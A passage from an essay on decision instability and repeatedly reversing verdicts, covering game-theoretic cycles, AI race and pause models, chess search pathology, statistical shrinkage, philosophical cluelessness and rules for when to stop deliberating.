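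Cycles also predicted fairly well which games would keep six more realistic learning rules from reaching equilibrium, including one rule that anticipates the opponent's next move. Pangallo and colleagues conclude that players in complicated, competitive games will usually not reach equilibrium, unless real games differ from random ones in some way that still needs explaining. One difference is that similar moves in a random game have unrelated results, whereas a company that develops its technology slightly more slowly can expect nearly the same result. That probably prevents some cycles, but not all, because small changes in output also have small effects for Cournot's firms, and they can still cycle.

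### Death in Damascus

A person can be caught in a similar cycle even when nobody is reacting to her. In an old story, a man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo, the city listed in Death's appointment book, and Death finds him there. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper turned this story into a decision problem in 1978. The man knows that Death filled in the book weeks ago, using very reliable predictions, and that he will die only if he is in the city listed there.

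If he is inclined to go to Aleppo, he has evidence that the book names Aleppo, so he should stay in Damascus. But once he is inclined to stay, he has evidence that the book names Damascus. Suppose the book is right 90% of the time and his credence that he will go to Aleppo is 0.7. His credence that the book names Aleppo should then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.66. He has a 66% chance of surviving if he stays and a 34% chance if he goes. The chances are equal only when his credence that he will go is 0.5.

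Whether he gets there depends on how strongly he reacts, as it did for the firms. If he changes his credence by half the difference between the two chances, it goes from 0.7 to 0.54 to 0.508 and settles at 0.5. If he changes it by one and a quarter times the difference, it alternates between 0.7 and 0.3 forever. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, notes that reasonable rules always converge in this problem if the man adjusts continuously, but rules that work in separate steps may oscillate.

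Philosophers disagree about whether the man must reach this balanced state before he acts. Frank Arntzenius thinks a rational person is always in it, since an ideal reasoner would never have the wrong credences. This fits the limits on how often a Bayesian can change her mind, because a man who can see that his credence will return from 0.7 to 0.3 should already have moved it. Arntzenius also regards acting from the balanced state as performing a mixed act. James Joyce reaches a similar conclusion because he thinks we should use all the free information we can get before deciding, and each change in the man's inclination gives him more of it until he is balanced.

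Armendt thinks neither requirement is necessary. The man should do whatever looks best given his beliefs when he has to act, even if another minute of thought would have changed his mind. Armendt points out that deliberation usually takes time or effort, and that the balanced state can be very hard to calculate when the options aren't symmetrical. He says that in practice all three can accept the same advice for problems like this, which is to notice that the options will end up tied and "just pick".

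That advice seems too relaxed if the predictor can also foresee how people pick. The book will be right nine times in ten about a man who picks in his usual way, whereas a man who tosses a coin that the predictor can't foresee will survive half the time. Armendt would presumably reply that the book is already written, so once the man is balanced, both methods give him an even chance. The coin is clearly safer, at least against a living rival who adjusts to our habits.

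Armendt's best point is that an intuition about a deliberation ladder may just reflect where someone stopped reasoning. In a problem by Andy Egan, Mary is deciding whether to shoot a rival. She is a good shot, but most people who choose to shoot have a brain lesion that makes them miss, and missing would be a disaster for her. Egan finds it obvious that she shouldn't shoot. Armendt replies that this intuition comes from taking exactly one step. Once Mary decides not to shoot, she has evidence that she lacks the lesion and would hit her rival after all.

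### Racing with less and less safety

"If we slow down, they will speed up" is a common argument in debates about dangerous technology, and the third rung of the nanotechnology ladder relied on it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this argument, in which teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of ability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

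Suppose two teams each think the other's success would be as bad as a disaster. Neither knows how able it or its rival is, and giving up all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest ability to the highest. If one team takes full precautions, the other does best with a safety level of 0.82. The best reply to 0.82 is 0.70, then 0.62, then 0.57, and so on down to 0.5. If the first team instead takes no precautions, the replies rise through 0.33, 0.44 and 0.48 to the same 0.5.

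This ladder converges without reversals because each team changes its safety in the same direction as its rival, whereas Cournot's firms oscillate because each moves in the opposite direction to its rival. The stable outcome for the teams is a 50% risk of disaster, even though both would be better off if both were fully safe.

The equilibrium safety level here is 1/(*e* × *n*), or 1 if that is lower, where *n* is the number of teams and *e*, the enmity between them, runs from 0 to 1. The risk rises to 80% with five teams and full enmity, and falls to zero with two teams and an enmity of one half. Information also makes the race more dangerous. If two teams with full enmity each know their own ability, or both teams' abilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and a leader that knows its rival is close behind has more reason to neglect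 safety.

### Would rivals race whatever we did?

The answer is much simpler in some models. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus some fraction of its rival's. A country that pauses alone loses security, so both reduce safety to the minimum. But this formula has no term for a disaster that would harm both countries. Leaving it out treats that danger as too distant to affect the decision, which is what a supporter of slowing down would dispute.

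*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes the risk of catastrophe and allows catastrophe to be worse than losing the race. Two states choose whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they race. There are four possibilities, depending on how bad the states think a catastrophe would be and how far apart they are.

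| Situation | Stable outcome | If we pause, the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Races |
| Trust | Both race, or both pause | Pauses if it trusts us to do the same |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the other races | Races if it is behind |
| Safe harmony | Both pause | Pauses |

Every row has at least one stable outcome, so the reversals can end in every case. The trust case has two, much as an endless chain of defeating arguments has two consistent sets of winners. Roussel and colleagues argue that the world is moving towards a stable pause, because experts and the public increasingly see uncontrolled superintelligence as very dangerous. However, polls are weak evidence of what a government would do in a race, and the outcome depends on how governments weigh catastrophe against losing.

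### When a pause holds

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, asked whether companies that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm's AI is more advanced than safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

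They compare racing at full speed with pacing, in which firms advance together no faster than safety research. Which is stable depends on the hazard rate from racing. The table uses their example profit values, in which a firm's profits rise with its own progress twice as fast as they fall with its rival's. The hazard rates are per unit of the model's time, so they can't be read as yearly risks.

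| Stable behaviour | Safety research at half of racing speed | Safety research at nine tenths of racing speed |
|---|---|---|
| Racing only | Hazard below 0.5 | Hazard below 0.1 |
| Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Pacing only | Above 1 | Above 0.2 |

The lower threshold is what a firm gives up by slowing down when its rival slows down too. The upper threshold is what it gives up by slowing down when its rival keeps racing, which is more because the firm also falls behind. Between the two thresholds, each firm does best by doing what it expects the other to do, so either prediction, "they will speed up" or "they will slow down with us", can turn out correct if both firms believe it.

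Suppose the hazard rate is 0.9 and safety research moves at half of racing speed. If a firm with a small lead slows down against a rival committed to racing, it loses only about 1.5% of its expected profits. That loss is enough to keep both firms racing, even though both would prefer pacing.

In the pacing equilibrium, the firm that is behind speeds up when the leader slows down, but only until it catches up. Both firms then continue at the speed of safety research. So even if rivals will speed up, whether that is a reason to race depends on what they do after catching up.

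A reckless rival, like the irresponsible developers on the nanotechnology ladder, would keep going even if the leader slowed down. At high enough hazard rates, the leader still gains by slowing down for a while, because its own technology determines the danger until the rival catches up. After that, slowing down no longer lowers the risk. The argument for pausing unilaterally is therefore strongest for a developer with a long lead.

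Secrecy makes pacing harder to maintain. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm learns what its rival has built only after a delay, when the rival releases it. A firm that cheats can then build a lead before its rival responds. If the hazard rate is constant at 0.9, the value from the example above, pacing is stable as long as the delay is less than about 0.61 units of time. At a hazard rate of 0.6, the limit is only 0.09. Above the upper threshold, pacing can survive any delay, because racing is too dangerous even for a firm that cheats without being caught.

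This seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, where information increased the danger. In that paper's model, teams choose their safety level once, so knowing how close a rival is can only affect how much risk they take. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to each other, so a firm that sees what its rival is doing can threaten to resume racing if the rival does. An AI agreement would therefore benefit most from inspections that reveal whether anyone is speeding up, but publishing exactly how far ahead each developer is might do some harm in a race that is almost over.

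This model has only two firms, and they agree about the danger. Adding rivals may make restraint harder. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showing that when an industry splits into more firms, it shifts resources towards speed. On the other hand, Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits as the cost of a disaster, and pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms' owners also cared about the harm to everyone else.

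There is a little evidence about how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was 50% faster and paid more each round, but it added to a player's risk of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at a maximum of 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference.

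The researchers also found that participants were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so, with roughly 1.8 times the odds, and tended to take more risks when they were behind. Because these comparisons weren't planned, other experiments should check them. If the results hold up, people in a race tend to show restraint when their rivals do, and where there are two equilibria, this favours the more hopeful one. But the players risked only their own winnings, and nobody has shown that companies or governments would respond in the same way to a danger they share.

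## What an estimate is worth after a few rungs

People usually have to act before they know whether the reversals on a ladder have ended, so they need to know how far to trust the verdict they have. Bostrom compares them to a chess player. There are far too many sequences of moves to follow each one to the end of the game, so a player or a program looks perhaps a dozen plies ahead (a ply is one move by one side) and then uses a rough formula to judge the resulting positions. A typical formula adds up the value of each side's pieces and gives some credit for mobility, a safe king and control of the centre.

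Economists do something similar when they judge a policy by its effects on national income, unemployment, inequality and the environment. Bostrom looks for a formula that utilitarians could use, and first suggests choosing whatever gives humanity the best chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. Since that is still hard to judge, he adds some more visible signs of progress: more wisdom, more international cooperation, and faster development of technologies that reduce the danger than of those that increase it. Chess players learned the weights in their formula from a huge number of finished games, but nobody has that kind of feedback on the far future.

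### Where a chess program stops

A chess program's verdict can depend on how deep it searches, because the side that moved last has just improved its position and the other side hasn't replied. If each move in a level position gains 0.3 of a pawn, the program's score goes +0.3, 0, +0.3, 0 as it looks one, two, three and four plies ahead. Programmers call this the odd–even effect. Bostrom's voting ladder has the same pattern, with odd rungs favouring voting and even rungs favouring staying at home.

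One remedy is to average the scores at two successive depths, which here gives a steady +0.15. If we average each rung of the voting ladder with the one before it, starting from the third, the invented figures become +$220 twice, +$20 three times, and then −$15, −$25 and −$50. The verdict then changes once instead of eight times. But averaging makes the estimate worse if the later rung is right. If a voter had valued her hour at $30 by mistake and a later rung corrected this, averaging would keep half of the error.

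Programs also avoid stopping in the middle of an exchange of captures. Suppose the last move a program considers is its queen taking a pawn. Its formula counts the pawn as a gain, but one ply later the opponent takes the queen, which is worth about nine pawns, and the program is about eight behind. In a quiescence search, the program keeps following captures past its planned depth and applies its formula only when the position is calm. The equivalent on a ladder would be to wait until people have tried the obvious replies to a startling new argument before acting on it. However, a program can recognise a calm position because the rules of chess give it a complete list of captures. There is no such list of replies to an argument, so one that nobody has answered may be sound, or people may not have looked at it closely.

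Stopping too early can also hide a bad outcome. In a discussion among chess programmers, *Pathology on Game trees*, one contributor describes the horizon effect, in which a program makes delaying moves that push an inevitable loss just beyond the depth it searches.

### When looking further makes decisions worse

Searching deeper doesn't always improve decisions. In *Pathology on Game Trees*, Nau (1980) described an infinite class of games in which deeper search makes a program's decisions "more and more random". According to Nau (1983), this happens with a wide range of evaluation formulas.

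To see how, suppose that players in a game always have two moves, and that wins and losses occur at random among the final positions. At every level, 62% of positions are won for the player about to move, and the program's formula misjudges one position in ten at any depth. The program works backwards, assuming each side will choose its best move. A position is lost only if both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent. If the program misjudges either of them, it judges the lost position to be won, so it now misjudges 19% of lost positions. It misjudges only 7% of won positions, but its overall error rate rises from 10% to nearly 12% after one ply, and to about 19% after four.

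Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, asked what causes this pathology and whether it occurs in real games. They ran simulations, then tested two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the eight-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. They found it in some situations in all three games and concluded it was more common than people had thought. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, summarise the conditions that make it worst: many moves to choose from, nearby positions with unrelated values, and a formula that gives only a few distinct scores. They add that it wasn't widespread in real games.

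A large number of moves gives the program more chances to misjudge one of them, and a formula with few possible scores can't distinguish a slightly better position from a much better one. Similarity between nearby positions helps because it lets the program judge the same thing several times. In the extreme case, where both moves from any position lead to equally good results for the player, a formula with the same 10% error rate would give the program an error of about 0.3% after four plies of search, instead of 19%.

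Chess programs usually play better when they search deeper. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Don Beal and Martin Smith showed in 1994 that this holds even if the program scores the final positions at random. This is probably because the highest of thirty random numbers is usually higher than the highest of three. The program therefore tends to choose positions in which it has many moves, and in chess these tend to be good. On a deliberation ladder, the same effect would favour the side for which people can think of more arguments, which may not be the better side.

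Nguyen and Ramanujan found that pathology can also affect the search method behind the Go program AlphaGo, which averages the results of many continuations. In one of their games, only one move from a winning position keeps the win. If each position offers two moves, a player who is winning now will be winning in 75% of the positions two plies later, compared with 50% for a player who is losing now. After six plies the figures are 67% and 66%. A program that gave every continuation equal weight would therefore give the two players nearly the same score, even if it evaluated each final position perfectly.

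### Where the comparison with a ladder fails

A ladder seems to meet all three conditions for pathology: there are many possible considerations, each rung reverses the last, and the verdict has only two values. But in a game, the program's errors grow because it repeatedly chooses the best-looking of several misjudged positions. Someone who adds up reasons for and against an action doesn't do this, and she has no opponent choosing the most damaging reply unless she always looks for that reply herself.

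Pathology can occur even without an opponent, though. *Thinking Too Much* describes it as a practical problem in pathfinding, where a program plans a route. The program chooses the route that looks best, which may be one whose length it has underestimated.

Going further up a ladder can also make a person's estimate worse because she may misjudge the size of what she finds. Suppose an undiscovered consideration has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20. Leaving it out gives her estimate a typical error of 20. If she discovers it but can judge its size only with a typical error of 30, counting it in full raises the error in her estimate to 30.

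### Shrinking the estimate

Her mistake was to take the new consideration at face value. She should have counted only part of it:

20²/(20² + 30²) = 400/1,300, or about 31%

That would have reduced the error to about 17, less than if she had ignored the consideration. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls a rough measurement towards the prior, which is what she would have expected before measuring. If she measures the consideration at +65, she should count it as +20. The rougher her measurement, the more she should shrink it.

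Bostrom gives similar advice without a formula. He says that someone who meets an argument with radical implications should change her expected values by less than first seems right, because people keep discovering new crucial considerations. But the prospect of new considerations doesn't justify a smaller change by itself, since her estimate should stay where it is if they are equally likely to favour either side. The estimate should shrink if she has probably misjudged the argument's size, or if such arguments tend to provoke replies that weaken them. For example, if arguments that first seemed worth 100 units had typically turned out to be worth 30, she should count the next one at 30% of its apparent size.

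She needs to shrink her estimates more when she chooses among several options. Suppose ten projects are all worth nothing, and her estimate of each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 20. The highest of her ten estimates will be about +31 on average, so she will choose a worthless project and expect a large benefit. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. It resembles the pathology in games because in both cases choosing the best-looking option also selects for error.

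Shrinkage can reverse a verdict, because precisely known costs don't shrink. In the voting example, the speculative benefit of voting was $500 and the voter's hour cost $30. If she should count only 5% of the benefit, voting is worth $25 and she should stay at home. Shrinkage can also change which project looks best. Suppose the true values of projects have a standard deviation of 20 around zero. A project estimated at +50 with an error of 60 shrinks to +5, while one estimated at +15 with an error of 10 shrinks only to +12.

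These figures assume that both the true values and her errors follow normal distributions. She should shrink a huge estimate very little if real effects are sometimes enormous but her errors rarely are, and almost to nothing if the reverse is true. For a rung on a new scale, she may have no good way to tell which case applies.

### What a weak verdict is still worth

Suppose she has done all this and estimates the value of an action at +10, where doing nothing is worth zero. Suppose also that the total effect of the considerations she hasn't found is normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20. There is then about a 31% chance that the action is worse than doing nothing, but its expected value is still +10.

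If she could learn the truth before deciding, she would act only when the true value was positive. In the 31% of cases where acting would have been a mistake, she would avoid an average loss of about 13, so learning the truth first would add 0.31 × 13, or about 4. This is the most that further thought could be worth to her for this decision.

| Standard deviation of what she hasn't found | Chance that the sign is wrong | Average value of acting now | Added by learning the truth first |
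|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 10 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 16% | 10 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 31% | 10 | 4 |
| 50 | 42% | 10 | 15 |
| 100 | 46% | 10 | 35 |

On this view, a verdict that is wrong 46% of the time is still worth acting on if the reasoner has to choose now. But the amount she would gain from learning more changes as she goes down the table.

The average is most reassuring when she makes many separate decisions. Over 100 decisions like the one with a standard deviation of 20, her expected gain is 1,000 and the chance of an overall loss is less than one in a million, if the missing considerations are independent across decisions. If the same missing considerations affect all 100 decisions equally, the chance of an overall loss is still 31%. Decisions about AI or the far future probably share many missing considerations, so making many such decisions gives less protection against an overall loss.

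### Greaves on two kinds of cluelessness

All these calculations need a single number for the average of the considerations the reasoner hasn't found. Greaves's *Cluelessness* separates cases where we can defend such a number from cases where we may not be able to.

Her harmless case is helping an old lady across the road. The help delays other people by a few seconds, which changes whom they meet and eventually which children they conceive. Everything those children do is then a consequence of the help. These consequences are far larger than the benefit to the old lady and, like the steps of a random walk, they are very unlikely to cancel out. We can therefore never be much more than 50% confident that helping will be better than not helping.

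However, for every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. If we give the two stories equal credence, they contribute nothing to the difference in expected value, and only the benefit to her remains.

The philosopher James Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, under which we give possibilities equal credence when we have no more reason to believe one than another. The principle can give contradictory probabilities. If someone takes a book from a shelf and we know only that its cover has a single colour, the chance that it is red is one half if we divide the possibilities into red and not red, but one in ten if we list ten colours. Greaves replies that this shows only that we must restrict the principle. We clearly need it in some cases, such as tossing a coin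 we know nothing about, and she thinks the mirror-image stories about the old lady are another such case.

She calls the harder kind complex cluelessness. We have some reasons to think the unforeseen effects of one action tend to be much better, other reasons to think the same of the alternative, and no clear way to weigh them against each other. Her example is a charity that distributes bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives also affects the size of the population, perhaps for generations. The total effect of that change could be larger than the benefit to the children themselves, and there are reasonable arguments both that it is good and that it is bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, and inconclusive arguments about a claim don't require us to give it a credence of one half.

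Greaves suggests representing this state of mind with a set of probability functions instead of one. The bednets are the better choice according to some functions in the set but not others. She considers three rules for choosing. The most permissive rule allows an action unless some alternative is better according to every function. The strictest allows it only if no alternative is better according to any function, which could rule out every option. Under the third, whether the action is allowed is indeterminate when the functions give different results.

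She finds the third rule the most promising because it might explain why such choices feel so uncomfortable. The permissive rule treats them like the choice facing the donkey in the old story, between two equally good piles of hay, and most people would happily pick either pile.

### An interval that contains zero

In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) goes further and argues that we are in this position with every choice we make for the good of the whole universe. The argument has three premises. First, preferring one action on impartial grounds requires some reason to expect that an ideal reasoner in our position, able to add up all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value than the alternative. Second, if our picture of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no reason to expect that reasoner's value for the action to be higher, lower or the same. Third, our picture is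 that coarse, largely because of possibilities we have never imagined. He concludes that we have no impartial reason to prefer any action to any other, though we may still have other kinds of reasons, such as honesty or compassion.

DiGiovanni's earlier essay, *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), explains how to calculate with such a coarse picture. We list the broad possibilities, including a catch-all for the ones we haven't imagined, and consider every reasonable way of assigning them precise probabilities and values. Each assignment gives an action an expected value, so together they give it a range. One action is better than another only if its expected value is higher under every assignment.

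His example is research on AI control, which aims to prevent AI systems from escaping human oversight. In one calculation, the research makes it 2 percentage points less likely that rogue AIs will determine the future, and 1 point more likely that relatively benevolent humans will. If a future under rogue AIs is worth 0.7 and one under these humans is worth 2, the research is worth +0.0058, with two smaller effects included. If the future under these humans is worth only 0.2, the total is −0.0122.

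The sign changes when that future is worth about 1.42. Someone who treated every value between 0.2 and 2 as equally likely would use the average, 1.1, and get −0.0032. DiGiovanni rejects such averages because he sees no reason to weight the values equally. He also says he made up his ranges, to show that we have no grounds for narrower ones. But then the example only shows what happens if the ranges are that wide, and his opponents don't think they are. Greaves and MacAskill, whom he quotes, think no reasonable amount of imprecision undermines the case for working on AI risk.

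### Why a small improvement doesn't break the tie

Having no reason to prefer either option is different from thinking they are equally good. Suppose one reasoner values an action at exactly zero, the same as doing nothing, and another values it at anywhere from −8 to +12. Someone then improves the action by a known amount.

| Improvement | Estimate that started at exactly 0 | Range that started at −8 to +12 |
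|---|---|---|
| None | 0, indifferent | −8 to +12, no verdict |
| 1 | +1, act | −7 to +13, no verdict |
| 5 | +5, act | −3 to +17, no verdict |
| 9 | +9, act | +1 to +21, act |

The second reasoner agrees that the improved action is better than the original, because it is worth 1 more under every way of calculating. She still can't say whether either version is better than doing nothing. On a ladder, she would ignore many small considerations that would reverse a precise reasoner's verdict. She would have few reversals only because she would rarely reach a verdict.

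This can be costly. The philosopher Adam Elga describes two bets on a claim. The first wins $15 if the claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, and the second does the reverse. Anyone who takes both bets is certain to gain $5. But if her credence in the claim ranges from 10% to 80%, the first bet has an expected value between −$5 and +$12.50, and the second between −$7.50 and +$10. The permissive rule allows her to refuse each bet when it is offered and give up the certain $5. If she knows that the second bet is coming, she can avoid this by planning for both together.

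### Is a mean of zero justified?

The figures for the precise view depend on the assumption that undiscovered considerations average zero. In a passage DiGiovanni quotes, MacAskill defends this assumption for an action's distant and unpredictable effects, arguing that the chance they do harm cancels the chance they do even more good than expected. DiGiovanni replies that not knowing the direction of the unknown effects doesn't make them precisely balanced. Discovering a new one should change our beliefs about the others, which breaks the symmetry.

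But breaking the symmetry later doesn't show that it was wrong at the start. If we know nothing about how a coin is weighted, we can reasonably give heads a probability of one half before the first toss and two thirds after seeing it land heads. DiGiovanni's better argument is that we have already seen some of the tosses and don't know how they were selected. People who like to act may notice more reasons for acting, and cautious people may notice more reasons against it. Our interests, friends and reading also affect which considerations we find.

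Robi Rahman, a reader of DiGiovanni's summary, answered that if we know which way our estimates are biased, we should correct them and act on the result. DiGiovanni responded that we have evidence of biases in several directions and no clear way to combine it.

A precise reasoner doesn't need to assume that the considerations she has missed balance out. If she expects them to count against the action by 3 on average, she lowers her estimate from +10 to +7, and the remaining uncertainty has a mean of zero by definition. The disagreement is over whether she can defend any single number for this correction. If every correction between −5 and +5 is reasonable, her estimate lies between +5 and +15, and she should act under either view. If the corrections range from −15 to +15, her estimate lies between −5 and +25, and only the precise view gives a verdict. A reasoner whose estimate is far from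 zero may therefore not have to choose between the two views.

### What the success of forecasters shows

Lewis, another critic DiGiovanni quotes, thinks experience supports making precise guesses. People can forecast difficult geopolitical events better than chance, even though they can't list everything that might affect them. Lewis argues that judging which actions tend to do more good is a similar challenge, so our guesses about that should also be better than nothing. He is mainly concerned with practice, and thinks people like us make better decisions by choosing precise numbers and maximising expected value than by using ranges.

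Even a slight advantage over chance could be valuable. Suppose an action will either gain or lose 1,000 units, and we guess the outcome correctly 51% of the time. Following our guesses is worth 0.51 × 1,000 − 0.49 × 1,000, or 20 units on average.

DiGiovanni replies that nobody has checked our guesses about the total consequences of an action, so we don't know that they are right even 51% of the time. They might be biased by which possibilities occur to us. He also thinks that what we have failed to imagine may be different in kind from the surprises that good forecasters handle. The forecasting record is some evidence for our guesses, but he sees no clear way to weigh it against these reasons for doubt. If their accuracy could reasonably be anywhere from 48% to 54%, following them is worth between −40 and +80 units.

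Being right more often than not also isn't enough if mistakes do more harm than successes do good. If a right guess gains 100 units and a wrong one loses 110, guesses that are right 51% of the time lose about 3 units on average. Lewis's argument therefore needs evidence about the size of our mistakes as well as their number. Questions in forecasting tournaments are mostly about whether an event will happen, not how good or bad its consequences will be.

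DiGiovanni's argument, by contrast, could easily prove too much. Greaves points out that choosing a degree or deciding whether to have children also involves reasons that nobody knows how to weigh, yet few people feel clueless about such choices. She takes this as a sign that her own account of cluelessness may be mistaken. DiGiovanni would answer that we understand everyday life much better and have a long record of success in it, whereas people trying to improve the whole future have repeatedly found considerations that reversed their verdicts. This difference is real, but it is one of degree, and it doesn't determine how wide the range should be for a particular choice.

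DiGiovanni proposes testing forecasting methods in fields where people have discovered crucial considerations at different rates, to see which methods remain accurate as the discoveries become more frequent.

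## When to stop deliberating and how to act meanwhile

Tests of that kind would take years, and most people on a ladder have to decide sooner. Many keep thinking until they feel sure enough. Gregory Lewis, who defends precise guesses, thinks this is the wrong rule because on some questions nobody ever becomes sure. He thinks we should stop when our credence is resilient, meaning we don't expect further thought or information to change it much.

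Someone might have a 50% credence that a coin will land heads and a 50% credence that it will rain tomorrow. A good weather forecast could easily raise her credence in rain to 90%, but she can learn almost nothing about the coin before the toss. Her credence in heads is therefore more resilient, though she is equally unsure of both. Resilience also depends on what a person can find out. Lewis remarks that his great-great-great-grandfather's uncertainty about the weather was probably much more resilient, because he had no reliable forecasts.

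### The medical-school example

Lewis imagines a person with a credence of 0.6 that she should go to medical school. She expects that a year of thinking it over would move her credence by about 0.2. On the distribution Lewis uses, her credence has about a 30% chance of ending the year below 0.5, in which case she would choose something else, so the year may be worth taking.

Suppose she takes it and ends up at 0.58, but now expects another year to move her credence by only 0.05. She still thinks there is a 42% chance that medicine is the wrong choice, but another year has only about a 6% chance of changing her mind. Lewis thinks she should go ahead with medicine. If she had insisted on being 90% sure, she might have kept taking years off indefinitely.

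Suppose medical school is 100 units better than the alternative if it is the right choice and 100 units worse if it isn't. The first year of thought is then worth about 9 units and the second about a quarter of a unit. If each year's delay sets her back 5 units, she should think for one year but not a second.

### Judging resilience from past swings

People rarely know how much a year's thought will change their credence, so Lewis suggests looking at how much it has changed already. If the swings have become small, it is time to decide, even if the credence has settled at only 60%. If they are still large but shrinking, more thought will probably help. The hard case is a credence that goes from 70% to 40% to 55% and shows no sign of settling. Lewis would decide then too, because more thought has stopped improving the guess.

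Two of his readers objected to his graph of this case, which shows a credence wandering forever within a fixed band. Such a credence isn't a martingale, because someone whose credence is at the top of the band expects it to fall and should move it to the middle now. One of them added that a person whose opinion swings wildly during a debate should at some point conclude that she is bad at judging the arguments and react to them less.

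Lewis accepted that the band should have followed the current credence, and said he had been too lazy to draw it that way. He added that a person whose credence keeps swinging may either have started with a weak opinion and met a lot of strong evidence, or be overreacting, which tests of excess movement are meant to detect.

The objection makes his advice easier to defend. A credence that is still swinging isn't resilient, so by his rule she should apparently keep thinking. But if she corrects for the swings by moving to about 55% and staying there, her credence becomes resilient, and she should decide under the same rule.

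A more serious problem for ladders is that past swings show only how much the kind of thinking she has already done can move her. One reader described someone who has nearly settled on a career when she discovers effective altruism and has to rethink everything. A rung on a new scale would likewise force her to rethink a verdict on hardware or growth. Another reader pointed out that we notice when we have thought for too long, because the extra hours change nothing, but we seldom learn that we stopped too early, so he would err on the side of thinking longer.

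Lewis also advises trying an option when thinking has stopped helping. Three months in a job may teach someone more than four months of wondering whether to take it. He suggests that she wait until the trial ends to judge the job, so that she doesn't agonise throughout. This works for a career, but nobody can try faster economic growth for three months and then undo it.

### Bostrom's advice for an unsettled ladder

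Bostrom ends his 2014 talk with suggestions for people who suspect they have missed a crucial consideration. He warns them against acting hastily, especially in ways they can't undo.

Suppose a programme would run for ten years, its value per year is uncertain, with a mean of +10 and a standard deviation of 20, and one more year is enough to learn the true value. Committing to all ten years now is worth 100 on average. Waiting a year and then starting only if the value is positive is worth about 126. Starting now with the freedom to stop after a year is worth about 136.

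The advantage disappears if we learn nothing during the year. Committing is then worth 100, as is starting with the freedom to stop, while waiting is worth 90. The advice to keep our options open therefore depends on the ladder eventually becoming clearer. Waiting can also be irrevocable, as it would be if humanity died of some other cause while waiting for safer AI.

Bostrom's suggestion to invest in more analysis depends on the same assumption. In the random-walk model, raising the share of variance found from half to three quarters lowers the chance of a wrong verdict from 25% to 17%, which could be worth a great deal if the stakes are high. But if equally large considerations never run out, more analysis doesn't make the verdict more reliable.

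He also suggests giving more weight to nearer and more convenient aims. Someone who is partly selfish and partly altruistic might act on her selfish aims while her verdict about the altruistic ones keeps reversing. To combine moral theories, he proposes an imaginary parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain over what to do. If the utilitarian delegates can't tell which policy they want, they presumably have little to bargain for, and the other delegates will decide.

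This gives the person something to do, but it doesn't tell her which action is best for the long-term future. It also requires her to treat the altruistic side as having no verdict. If she acts on expected value instead, and her estimate for the far future is slightly positive but involves billions of lives, that estimate would still outweigh her nearer aims.

### Signposts

Bostrom's signposts are meant to help people who can't calculate the effects of each action from scratch. A good signpost has to be a compromise between how sure we are that it points the right way and how easy it is to use. "Maximise expected value" certainly points the right way, but it doesn't help anyone judge a particular project. The number of people in a room is easy to count, but we have little idea whether a higher number would be better.

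To see why a compromise is best, suppose we choose a project because it seems to increase some quantity. If there is an 80% chance that more of the quantity is good and an independent 80% chance that the project really increases it, the project has a 68% chance of pushing in the right direction, including a 4% chance that we are wrong about both, so that the errors cancel. If the chances are 95% and 60%, in either order, this falls to 59%.

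His own list from 2014 was tentative, and he expected others to disagree with it.

| Bostrom's best guess | Quantities |
|---|---|
| More or faster | Biological enhancement of human thinking; methods for controlling AI; the leading AI project's lead over its rivals; the effective altruism movement; international peace and cooperation |
| Less or slower | Computer hardware; AI; whole brain emulation (copying a human brain in software); synthetic biology; nanotechnology |
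| Hard to tell | Economic growth; prevention of small and medium-sized catastrophes |

Bostrom's reason for the last entry is that a smaller catastrophe might lead people to put better safeguards in place against a larger one. Some of his more confident entries could also reverse. He called the growth of effective altruism "robustly good", but a movement that warns people about AI could backfire in the way DiGiovanni described.

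### Does building capacity escape the ladder?

Bostrom's most general suggestion is to improve civilisation's capacity to deliberate wisely about such questions. He cares more about helping people use their power well than about giving them more of it. This seems a natural response to a ladder, because wiser successors could act on considerations that nobody has found yet. Their wisdom should be more valuable the more of these considerations we think we have missed.

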